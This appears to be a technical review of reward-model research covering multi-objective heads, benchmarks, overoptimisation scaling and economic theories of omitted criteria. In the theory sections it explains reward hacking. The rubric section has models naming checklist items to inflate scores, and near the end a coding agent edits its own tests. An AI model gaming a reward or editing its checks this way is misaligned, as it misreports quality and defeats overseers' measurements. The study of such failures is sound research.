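ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it uses. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the gating network with one fixed set of weights, learned in the same setup. The table includes a pairwise preference model from *RLHF Workflow* that reads both responses together and predicts which is better.

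| Model | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Chat | Safety | Prior sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 65.1 | 86.4 | 99.4 | 87.8 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 62.3 | 92.5 | 99.4 | 90.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ArmoRM, gated weights | 76.8 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Pairwise preference model | 65.8 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 74.6 | 85.7 |

The largest gains were in Chat Hard and Reasoning, which Lambert and colleagues considered the hardest categories. Accuracy in Chat stayed at 99.4% with the fixed weights but fell by 2.5 points with the gating network.

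ArmoRM was first on the RewardBench leaderboard when Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) announced it in a blog post that May, but it didn't stay there long. By January 2025, RLHFlow was reporting a score of 95.4 for its own later reward model, based on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

### Dimensions, readout or data?

The first two rows of the table are the most informative about capacity. With fixed weights, u is the same for every prompt, so this version of ArmoRM, like the model it came from, applies one linear direction to the same hidden states. Replacing the old direction with a new one raised accuracy in Reasoning from 86.4% to 92.5%. The hidden states must already have contained the information needed to get those extra pairs right, but the original head didn't use it.

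A lack of dimensions can't explain the gain from 83.6 to 89.0 either, because the hidden states are identical before and after, and so are their width and effective dimension. The increase from one output to nineteen doesn't explain most of the gain, since the version with fixed weights also has nineteen heads and gained only 1.3 points overall. The other 4.1 points came from the gating network, which makes the weights depend on the prompt. This network accounts for all of the improvement on Chat Hard, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points with fixed weights and then rose by 14.5 with the gating network.

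In the world-model experiment described earlier, a network trained on one weighted sum encoded only one direction. ArmoRM's network was trained on single overall preferences, yet its hidden states supported a better direction than the one its own head had learned, probably because Llama had learned a great deal from text before its reward-model training.

It is much less clear that separating the criteria caused the improvement. ArmoRM learned from 1.9 million ratings and about a million preference pairs. Some of this information was probably new to the frozen network, though for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and SHP, Wang and colleagues used pairs that the original model's developers had already prepared. The fixed-weight and gated versions learned from the same pairs, so extra pairs alone don't explain the 4.1-point difference between them. But the fixed-weight version could adjust only nineteen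 weights, which limited how much it could learn from those pairs.

A similar gain in Reasoning was possible without the extra data. The pairwise preference model started from the same Llama model and learned from the same mixture of preference pairs as the Bradley-Terry model, but scored 94.7% in Reasoning, a gain three quarters as large as ArmoRM's. Training changed its whole network, so this isn't a clean comparison of readouts. In Chat Hard, the pairwise model was hardly better than the Bradley-Terry model.

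Two further experiments would test how much the nineteen criteria contribute to accuracy. The first is to train a single new head on the frozen hidden states, using all of the gating network's preference pairs. If it matched the fixed-weight version, the nineteen sets of ratings would have added nothing to that version's accuracy. The second is to replace the nineteen heads with random directions and train a gating network on those. Random heads achieved much of the improvement on one model in the experiments with Decomposed Reward Models, so they might do well here too. If they did, training the heads on named criteria would matter for interpretation but add little accuracy.

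The hidden state could still cause some of the remaining errors. ArmoRM gets just over three quarters of the Chat Hard pairs right, while a reward model based on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 gets 87.1% right. But a larger model differs in much more than width. In the same comparison, a Bradley-Terry model based on Yi-34B, which has a wider hidden state than Llama-3 8B, gets only 57.2% of the Chat Hard pairs right.

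RewardBench also tests only the final reward, and Wang and colleagues do not report how accurately each of the nineteen heads predicts ratings on new responses. The results show that the frozen hidden states contained useful information that the old head did not use, but they don't establish that the hidden states represent all nineteen criteria separately.

### Comparing ArmoRM with Skywork

Skywork, the single-output reward model discussed earlier, has the same width and number of layers as ArmoRM. Nadaf compared the two on the same preference pairs. Because ArmoRM's reward direction changes with the prompt, Nadaf represented it by the average of the nineteen heads' weights, leaving out the gating network and the verbosity correction.

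| Measurement | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between the directions of four qualities | 0.53 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| Components in common between two qualities' top tens | 9 or 10 | 6 to 8 |
| Cosines between the reward direction and six concepts | 0.25 to 0.34 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Average depth at which the score gap reaches half its final size | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

The four qualities are helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosines between their directions are positive in both models, and the two models' ranges overlap heavily. If we treat the cosines as correlations, the participation ratio of the four directions must be between 1.2 and 1.9 for Skywork and between 1.2 and 2.3 for ArmoRM, so we can't tell from these ranges which model separates the qualities more.

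The second row covers the attention and feed-forward components that contribute most to the score gap. Nadaf reports the overlap as a ratio, which the table gives as the number of shared components. Two random sets of ten out of 65 components would share only one or two. So the components overlap a good deal in both models, but less in ArmoRM, and Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM uses more specialised components for each quality.

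Nadaf also attributes the earlier and more variable depths in the last row to ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but this is hard to reconcile with how ArmoRM was built. Wang and colleagues froze the layers below the nineteen heads and the gating network before fitting either, so neither influenced those layers. Every component Nadaf measured belongs to the original Bradley-Terry model. The analysis also leaves out the gating network, so that network can't explain the results.

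The choice of readout could still matter, because the same components can contribute differently along a different direction. The size of the final gap may be a simpler explanation for the depths. ArmoRM's average final gap was 0.02 for correctness, 0.05 for verbosity, 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and the depths rise in the same order (0.64, 0.68, 0.73 and 0.78). When the final gap is small, random variation in an earlier layer can more easily exceed half of it. This would explain both the early depths and the large variation between pairs, but four averages are too few to confirm it.

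The concepts in the third row are agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align well with any of them. However, averaging nineteen heads can hide an alignment that appears when the gating network gives a few heads most of the weight. Even the average is somewhat related to the concepts. The cosine of 0.08 found for helpfulness is about five times the typical absolute cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016.

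Nadaf then added each concept's direction to the hidden states and measured the change in reward. Adding one unit of the helpfulness direction raised Skywork's reward by 0.85 and ArmoRM's by only 0.008. Most of this hundredfold difference comes from the models' different reward scales. The average reward gap on helpfulness pairs was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM, so the changes were about 13% and 10% of a typical gap.

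Several of the comparisons also rely on very few examples. The component-swapping test described earlier used one pair per quality. For ArmoRM, the mean rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.03, so the overlap in contributions is weak evidence of which components the model depends on. The tests for biases used one to three pairs each. In the length test, which had only three pairs, extra length made almost no difference to ArmoRM's reward, possibly because of the verbosity correction, and lowered Skywork's. In the tone test, which had only two, a confident tone raised ArmoRM's reward and lowered Skywork's.

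Repeating the analysis on the original Bradley-Terry model, with its own head, would separate the possible causes. It has the same network as ArmoRM, so any difference between the two models would come from the readout. If the original model also had early, variable depths and less overlap between components, the nineteen criteria would not explain the contrast with Skywork.

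## Experiments that vary the number of criteria

### Do reward models hold several criteria at once?

*Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests how well reward models represent separate criteria. Its developers froze each network, including ArmoRM's, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states for each of six criteria, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses per classifier. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings. The other labels come from HelpSteer, which also supplied training data for five of ArmoRM's heads. The Easy version has two labels per criterion, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the Hard version has three.

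| Accuracy on Hard (%) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (ArmoRM's network) | 81.4 | 67.7 | 44.9 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | 73.6 | 68.8 | 43.3 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 45.5 | 71.7 | 27.2 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

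No model ranked near the top on all six criteria. The developers suggest that the preference data may neglect some criteria, or that current training methods may balance the criteria poorly.

Accuracy falls sharply for correctness, coherence and complexity together in the last two rows, and in two other models. The classifiers for correctness and coherence did worse than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three labels. Width can't explain the drop, because the two Gemma models have hidden states of the same width and only one of them shows it. The classifiers themselves may have failed, since RM-Mistral-7B scored 72.6% for coherence on Easy.

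Some of the high scores may also be misleading. Five of the sixteen models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% for complexity on Easy, as they would if 90.9% of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers always chose it. If so, FsfairX's 90.8% is little evidence that it can classify complexity. Harmlessness is the clearest success, with FsfairX scoring 83.2% on Easy. RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5%, which is probably close to the score for always choosing the same label.

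The developers also tested whether these accuracies matter for training. They trained ten more reward models, using five amounts of preference data and two sizes of Llama, and used each one to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For every criterion, the reward model's accuracy on Hard correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained model beat its starting point on that criterion. But more preference data probably improved all six accuracies and all six win rates together. To show that information about correctness specifically improves correctness, they would need some reward models that are good at judging correctness and poor at judging safety, and others with the reverse.

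### Two criteria and hundreds of dimensions

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness preference pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both. They did this for six small language models with three random seeds each, producing 54 single-output reward models.

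The mixed models were usually less accurate than the specialists. The table compares each mixed model's accuracy with the average accuracy of its two specialists. Accuracy was measured on validation pairs of the kind each model had trained on.

| Language model | Width | Accuracy of mixed model | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 960 | 68.5% | 4.0 |
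| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2,048 | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 64.7% | 5.9 |

Two criteria need at most two dimensions, and the narrowest of these models has 576, so something other than capacity must explain why the shortfall almost disappears as the SmolLM2 models grow. The larger models may be better at recognising which prompts are dangerous. The GPT-2 models don't follow the same pattern, although the results for GPT-2 large varied a good deal between seeds.

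The specialists had learned nearly opposite preferences. On dangerous requests, the harmlessness model preferred the refusal 96% of the time and the helpfulness model 0.2% of the time. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the harmlessness model preferred the helpful answer 6% of the time and the helpfulness model 91% of the time. The mixed model did worse than the better specialist on each test, at 42% and 64%, but neither specialist would be much use for training an assistant.

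For each specialist model, Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data and set them to zero. This lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy on safety tasks by about 12 points. It lowered the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its accuracy on safety tasks by about 5.

Of all the neurons in the two sets combined, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either group of unshared neurons, but that alone would hardly explain such a difference.

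In a final test, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the average score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives compete for the same neurons. A simpler interpretation is that the shared neurons may mainly encode how strongly a response refuses the request. The harmlessness model would reward refusal and the helpfulness model would penalise it, so copying from the two models would have opposite effects. Two exactly opposed criteria have rank one, so they need fewer dimensions than two independent criteria. Although competition for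 neurons suggests that adding more would help, under this interpretation the model would still have to learn when refusal is appropriate, and a wider hidden state doesn't supply that information.

### Does adding criterion heads help?

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe SMORM, a method that trains a single network with two kinds of linear head. One head learns an overall score from preference pairs, and the others predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Both losses train the whole network, unlike in ArmoRM.

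They mainly tested whether SMORM resists reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's preference pairs and on ratings from HelpSteer2, keeping only the rated responses that also appeared in the pairs. SMORM therefore had extra labels but no extra text. They then optimised a policy on prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, and judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model fine-tuned on that dataset. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with n up to 405.

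GRM, an earlier method that also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold score under PPO but lowered it under best-of-n. ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, did the reverse. Adding the scores of a separately trained multi-objective model to those of an ordinary one helped under PPO but did worse than the ordinary model alone under best-of-n. SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests.

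SMORM did about equally well whether it used only the overall head at test time or averaged it with the criterion heads. The criteria evidently helped by changing what the network learned, so they could help even a model that outputs one number. SMORM's advantage against hacking is less clear with a larger network. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear hacking, although SMORM still had higher gold scores.

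On RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter SMORM scored 71.0%, compared with 64.2% for a model with only the overall head and 69.5% for the best version of GRM, but only SMORM was also trained on 20,000 rated responses. Joint training helped the criterion heads even more, raising their average score with Mistral from 66.0% to 79.9%. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM trained with 20,000 rated responses matched ArmoRM, which used 585,000.

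The paper's theory explains less than its experiments do. One theorem states that joint training lowers the error of both heads once there is enough data, because both datasets provide information about the same network parameters. Suppose the estimate of a parameter has a variance of 1/4 when it is based on the pairs alone and 1 when it is based on the ratings alone. Information is the inverse of variance, so together they provide 4 + 1 = 5 units and the variance falls to 1/5. But this assumes that one setting of the parameters is correct for both tasks. A network too small to represent both would have no such setting, so the theorem can't rule out interference.

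The other theorem relates the overall score r_s to the average criterion score r_m:

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε.

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a high overall score guarantees reasonable quality on the separate criteria. But the guarantee depends on ε, which can be large. Even two unrelated linear heads satisfy the inequality if ε is large enough. When no hidden state is longer than B, it is enough for ε to be B times the length of the difference between one head's weight vector and c times the other's. The inequality also doesn't preserve rankings. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, responses with overall scores of 2 and 1 must have criterion averages of at least 0 and −0.5, so their actual averages could be 0.1 and 0.9, which reverses their order.

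The SMORM experiments lack a useful control, a version whose second head predicts only the average of the ratings. If that version resisted hacking equally well, the benefit would come from having absolute ratings as well as comparisons, not from the number of criteria.

### From one criterion to five

Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of criteria more directly in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*. Their reward model, Similar, judges single steps by AI agents that operate websites and phones. Like ArmoRM, it has linear heads (five in this case) and a gating network. The scores for three criteria come from simulating how the task might continue after a step: helpfulness (whether the step contributes to completing the task), odds of success (how often the continuations succeed), and efficiency (how many steps it saves). GPT-4o rates the other two, relevance to the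 task and coherence with the previous step.

In the ablation, the agent simulated several actions at each step, and versions of Similar with different criteria chose among them. The table shows the average success rate for each number of criteria.

| Criteria | Combinations tested | Android World | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30.4% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 31.6% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 32.7% | 27.8% |
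| 3 | 1 | 34.3% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Which criteria a version used mattered as much as how many. The only three-criterion version contained all the simulated criteria, and it gained 15.3 points over the baseline on WebArena, compared with 17.6 for all five criteria. Relevance and coherence alone gained 1.9 points, and adding them to the other three gained another 2.3. The Android World differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, because the test used only about 35 tasks, or 30% of the benchmark's 116.

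The agents in *ARCO*, by contrast, did worse with nine criteria per step than with three, perhaps because the nine overlapped so much. Miao and colleagues report that the correlations between Similar's five criteria are all below 0.47. If their absolute values are also below 0.47, the earlier formula gives a participation ratio of at least 2.7 out of 5.

None of this tests capacity, because five criteria fit easily into the thousands of dimensions of the underlying Llama model. Each added criterion also brought both a new head and a new set of labels, so the ablation doesn't show which of the two helped.

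### Heads or labels?

*Learning What Matters* comes closer to separating them. Its model, VL-MDR, judges responses about images on 21 criteria, with a gate that uses the prompt to select and weight the relevant ones. The researchers trained five versions on the same 200,000 preference pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

| Heads | Preference labels per criterion | Gate | Accuracy on all pairs | Average over categories |
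|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| 21 | no | yes | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| 7 | yes | yes | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| 21 | yes | no | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| 21 | yes | yes | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The second and last rows differ only in whether the training data recorded which response was better on each relevant criterion. These labels added 2.1 points to accuracy on all pairs and 4.0 points to the average over categories. The researchers correctly conclude that extra heads are not enough without supervision for each criterion. But the model in the second row, trained without these labels, still achieves two thirds of the full model's improvement over a single head in accuracy on all pairs, so that gain needs some other explanation.

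One possible explanation is that the output has more numbers, and another is the gate, as in ArmoRM. The version without criterion preferences may still have learned from the labels used to train the gate, which state which criteria are relevant to each prompt. The new heads and gate also have 17.9 million parameters, whereas a single linear head on a hidden state of width 3,584 has 3,584 weights. A version with 21 heads, no gate and no labels for the criteria would help to separate these explanations.

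The labels are less varied than 21 criteria might suggest. Three AI judges compared the responses on the three most relevant criteria for each example. Before filtering, about 85% of these judgments agreed with the overall preference, so most repeated what the model could already learn from the pair. The labels were also unevenly distributed across the criteria. Locating objects accounted for 16.7% of them (about 160,000) and reasoning about code for 0.1% (about 1,000).

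VL-MDR did best with three active criteria, and every training example had labels for exactly three. With five active criteria, the model has to apply heads to kinds of prompt for which those heads had no preference labels. The peak at three may therefore be due to the labelling. Retraining with five labelled criteria per example would show whether the peak moves to five.

### Grouping thirty checks into three

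*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how many scores enter the reward while keeping the underlying criteria. Rubric rewards are usually weighted sums. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the rubric items for each prompt into two to five groups. In a medical rubric, the groups might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the symptoms and deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if the response satisfies every item in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

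The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward. They measured coverage (performance on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (performance on physicians' criteria that they did not use in training).

| Reward | Scores per response | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate items | one per item | 26.0 | 32.1 |
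| Groups with original wording | 2 to 5 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 2 to 5 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 1 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The sum of separate items did worst on appropriateness, by almost 9 points, although it should have done best if keeping more separate scores made a reward more faithful. Neither halving the maximum response length (27.1) nor reweighting the items (25.3) helped much.

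A sum gives an item the same reward however good the rest of the answer is. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items in two groups of five. Under a sum, satisfying one more item always adds 0.1. Under grouping, a group earns its 0.5 only if all five items hold, so the expected gain from satisfying one more item is 0.5 times the probability that the other four hold. If each of the four holds independently half the time, the expected gain is 0.03. If each holds 90% of the time, it is 0.33. Grouping therefore rewards finishing a nearly complete group more than collecting easy items from several groups.

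The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. This gain disappeared (−0.3) when the items were grouped in their original wording, and it was 2.2 under ProRubric.

The training algorithm compares eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. With a single all-or-nothing group, all eight responses got the same reward about two thirds of the time, which may explain the lower coverage.

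ProRubric reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, since the trained model still scores 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. The reward comes from a language model reading text, so the results are not direct evidence about the width of a hidden state. They show that a reward built from many criteria can fail badly even when a judge scores each criterion separately.

### Larger reward models

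The best-known experiment on reward-model size is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each one. The score from the large model rose at first and then fell, which is over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, it followed

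R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The coefficient α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell as size increased. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation before the true score declined.

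Comparing reward models of different sizes can't show whether width (the number of dimensions) or depth matters, because developers usually increase both together. The number of parameters in a standard transformer is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. By this formula, a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters, as does one with 128 layers and half the width.

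The target in this experiment was also a single number, so a final hidden state with one dimension could hold the large model's score exactly if the earlier layers could compute it. Every network had enough final dimensions, so the smaller ones must have failed for another reason, such as computing the score less accurately.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but gave no explicit law for its effect.

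### An experiment that separates criteria from width

None of these studies varies the number of criteria and the width of the hidden state independently. Among those that read several criteria from a hidden state, VL-MDR has the highest ratio of criteria to width, at 21/3,584, or about 0.006. The rank bound forces errors only at ratios above 1, so the failures in these experiments were not caused by having too many criteria for the width.

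A controlled experiment needs criteria that can be computed for any response, including those a policy generates during training. Sixteen rules that a program can check would be enough, for example that the response contains a date, includes a question or stays under 100 words. A language model would write responses that satisfy random combinations of the rules, so that each rule holds for half the responses and the rules are uncorrelated. In a second dataset, any two rules would be both satisfied or both broken in 90% of responses, giving them a correlation of 0.8.

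To vary the width of the heads' input without changing the rest of the network, the experiments would use a linear layer with k outputs, inserted just before the heads as in the test for a shortage of dimensions described earlier. Each run would train the whole network with 4, 8 or 16 criteria and with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. In a network of width 4,096, even the largest layer adds only about 66,000 weights, so depth and parameter count stay almost constant. Three seeds for each of the 15 combinations would take 45 training runs per dataset, fewer than the 54 that Tanwar and Atanasova carried out.

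The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest share of the variance that linear heads can lose:

| Criteria | Correlation | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15% | 10% | 0% |

If the capacity argument is right, the measured errors should follow these numbers. With four dimensions, errors should be lower for 16 correlated criteria than for 8 uncorrelated ones, even though the ratio of criteria to dimensions is twice as high. If errors grow with the number of criteria even when k is large enough, the supervision or the training is a more likely cause. Replacing the linear heads with small nonlinear ones would test whether the linear readout causes the errors.

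Experimenters should also control for the amount of supervision. Going from 4 criteria to 16 either quadruples the number of labels or leaves each criterion with a quarter as many, so they should run both versions. They should also train some models only on the sum of the criteria, then freeze the network and fit a new head for each criterion. If these heads fail with 16 criteria while models trained on separate labels succeed, the network had room to represent the distinctions between criteria but did not learn them from the sum.

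Finally, they should optimise a policy against each reward model, for example with best-of-n sampling, and count how many rules its chosen responses satisfy. They need to measure this separately because a reward model can get individual criteria wrong and still give the right reward. With 16 uncorrelated criteria and k = 4, the heads lose at least 75% of the variance, but their sum can be exact if one of the four remaining directions is the sum. Hacking that appears only when k is too small would support the capacity argument. If it is equally common at k = 16, adding dimensions won't fix it.

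## What is lost when everything becomes one number

A reward model can score every criterion correctly and still produce a bad reward, because developers usually combine the scores before training on them. This output step reduces N criteria to K signals, and K is often one. The Eckart–Young theorem concerns what linear heads lose inside the hidden state, so it doesn't cover this step. The relevant theory comes mostly from economics, which has long studied the problem of paying people for only part of what they do.

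### Rewards that omit something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot whose reward leaves out some of what a person cares about. The state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with each attribute. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's proxy reward depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

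Their first theorem states that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable. The paper's second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. If and only if the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set for every level u, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute can push utility below any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

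Suppose utility is engagement plus well-being, and well-being can be at most 10 − exp(engagement). The proxy is engagement alone.

| Engagement | Highest feasible well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | −10.1 | −7.1 |
| 5 | −138.4 | −133.4 |

If well-being can't fall below zero, engagement and utility both stop at 2.3. Without that floor, utility keeps falling. The increasing loss of well-being per unit of engagement matters as much as the omission does. If the constraint were that engagement plus well-being is at most 10, each unit of engagement would reduce well-being by one unit, and utility would stay at 10 however much the robot increased engagement.

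For a reward model, the damage from omitting a criterion therefore depends on how badly a response can fail on it. An impolite response can do only limited harm, but dangerous advice can do far more. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to the end, whereas developers usually stop training early or penalise drift from the original model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), utility is 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the first two raises utility to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then lowers it to 14.1 at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). Utility falls no further because negative values also use up resources in this example.

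Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a proxy with two attributes can reach the best state if utility is concave, the cost function is convex, the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged, and the person keeps updating the proxy. At each update, the person picks the attributes that give the most and the least extra utility per unit of resources. Optimising revenue and diversity from (1, 1, 7, 7) leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with utility 18. Optimising the other two then gives (5, 5, 5, 5). They acknowledge that holding every unmentioned attribute fixed would be hard in practice.

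The proxy is a single number throughout this work. If it included all L attributes in the right way, it would equal U and nothing would be lost.

### Omissions that change no ranking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result needs decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. They avoid both assumptions by defining two rewards as hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

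Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms, because the kitchen can at most offset one counted room. But a proxy that counts only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms. Treating rooms of different value as equal can also cause a reversal. It causes none if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the third room is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two above cleaning the third.

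Even the harmless omission of the kitchen becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy, and its true value is also 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy, but its true value is 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, any two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

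This standard is very strict, because a proxy fails it if even one bad pair of policies exists. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans both rooms and has no reason to avoid the kitchen. Omitting a criterion usually does damage only when that criterion competes with the others for something.

### Five axioms about effort

In Wang and Huang's model, the criteria compete for effort. Wang and Huang adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employer can't easily measure. It has five axioms:

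1. Quality has at least two dimensions. Call their number N.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
3. The AI system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Total effort is limited.
5. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

Wang and Huang chose axioms they think no alignment researcher would deny. The first and third are hard to dispute. The second is true of any real evaluation, but the missing dimensions may be trivial. The fourth is less certain than it looks, because a clear answer may take a language model no more computation than an unclear one.

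The main result needs further assumptions. Criterion i has a true value of wᵢ per unit of quality, and quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate. The AI system behaves as if it gave each criterion the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here rᵢ is the criterion's weight in the evaluation. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives behaviour in place of the true objective.

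Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured criterion then gets less effort than would be best, or at the extremes no more than would be best, and that total value falls. Unmeasured criteria have the lowest ratio of the weight the system gives them to their true weight. If effort on one of them did not fall, effort on every measured criterion would have to rise, and total effort would exceed the budget.

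Suppose there are three criteria, each with a true value of 1, and the evaluation measures only the first, with a weight of 1. Quality on each criterion is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best allocation divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. With λ = 0.5, the system's weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their squares are 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on measured criterion | Effort on each other criterion | Total value |
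|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.5, half the effort that the other criteria should get goes to the measured one, but total value falls by only 6%. The loss depends mostly on λ. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no estimates. They concede that effort on a measured criterion can also improve an unmeasured one, for example if careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence.

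Wang and Huang's model explains neglect well, but they present it as a unified explanation of reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives it a narrower role, citing finite-evaluation accounts to explain how an AI system can neglect omitted qualities without being malicious. It treats this neglect as distinct from exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests or tampering with the environment. For example, a coding agent that edits its own tests is doing more than saving effort on an unmeasured quality.

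### The distortion index

Wang and Huang's distortion index Dᵢ is the system's weight on a criterion divided by its true weight:

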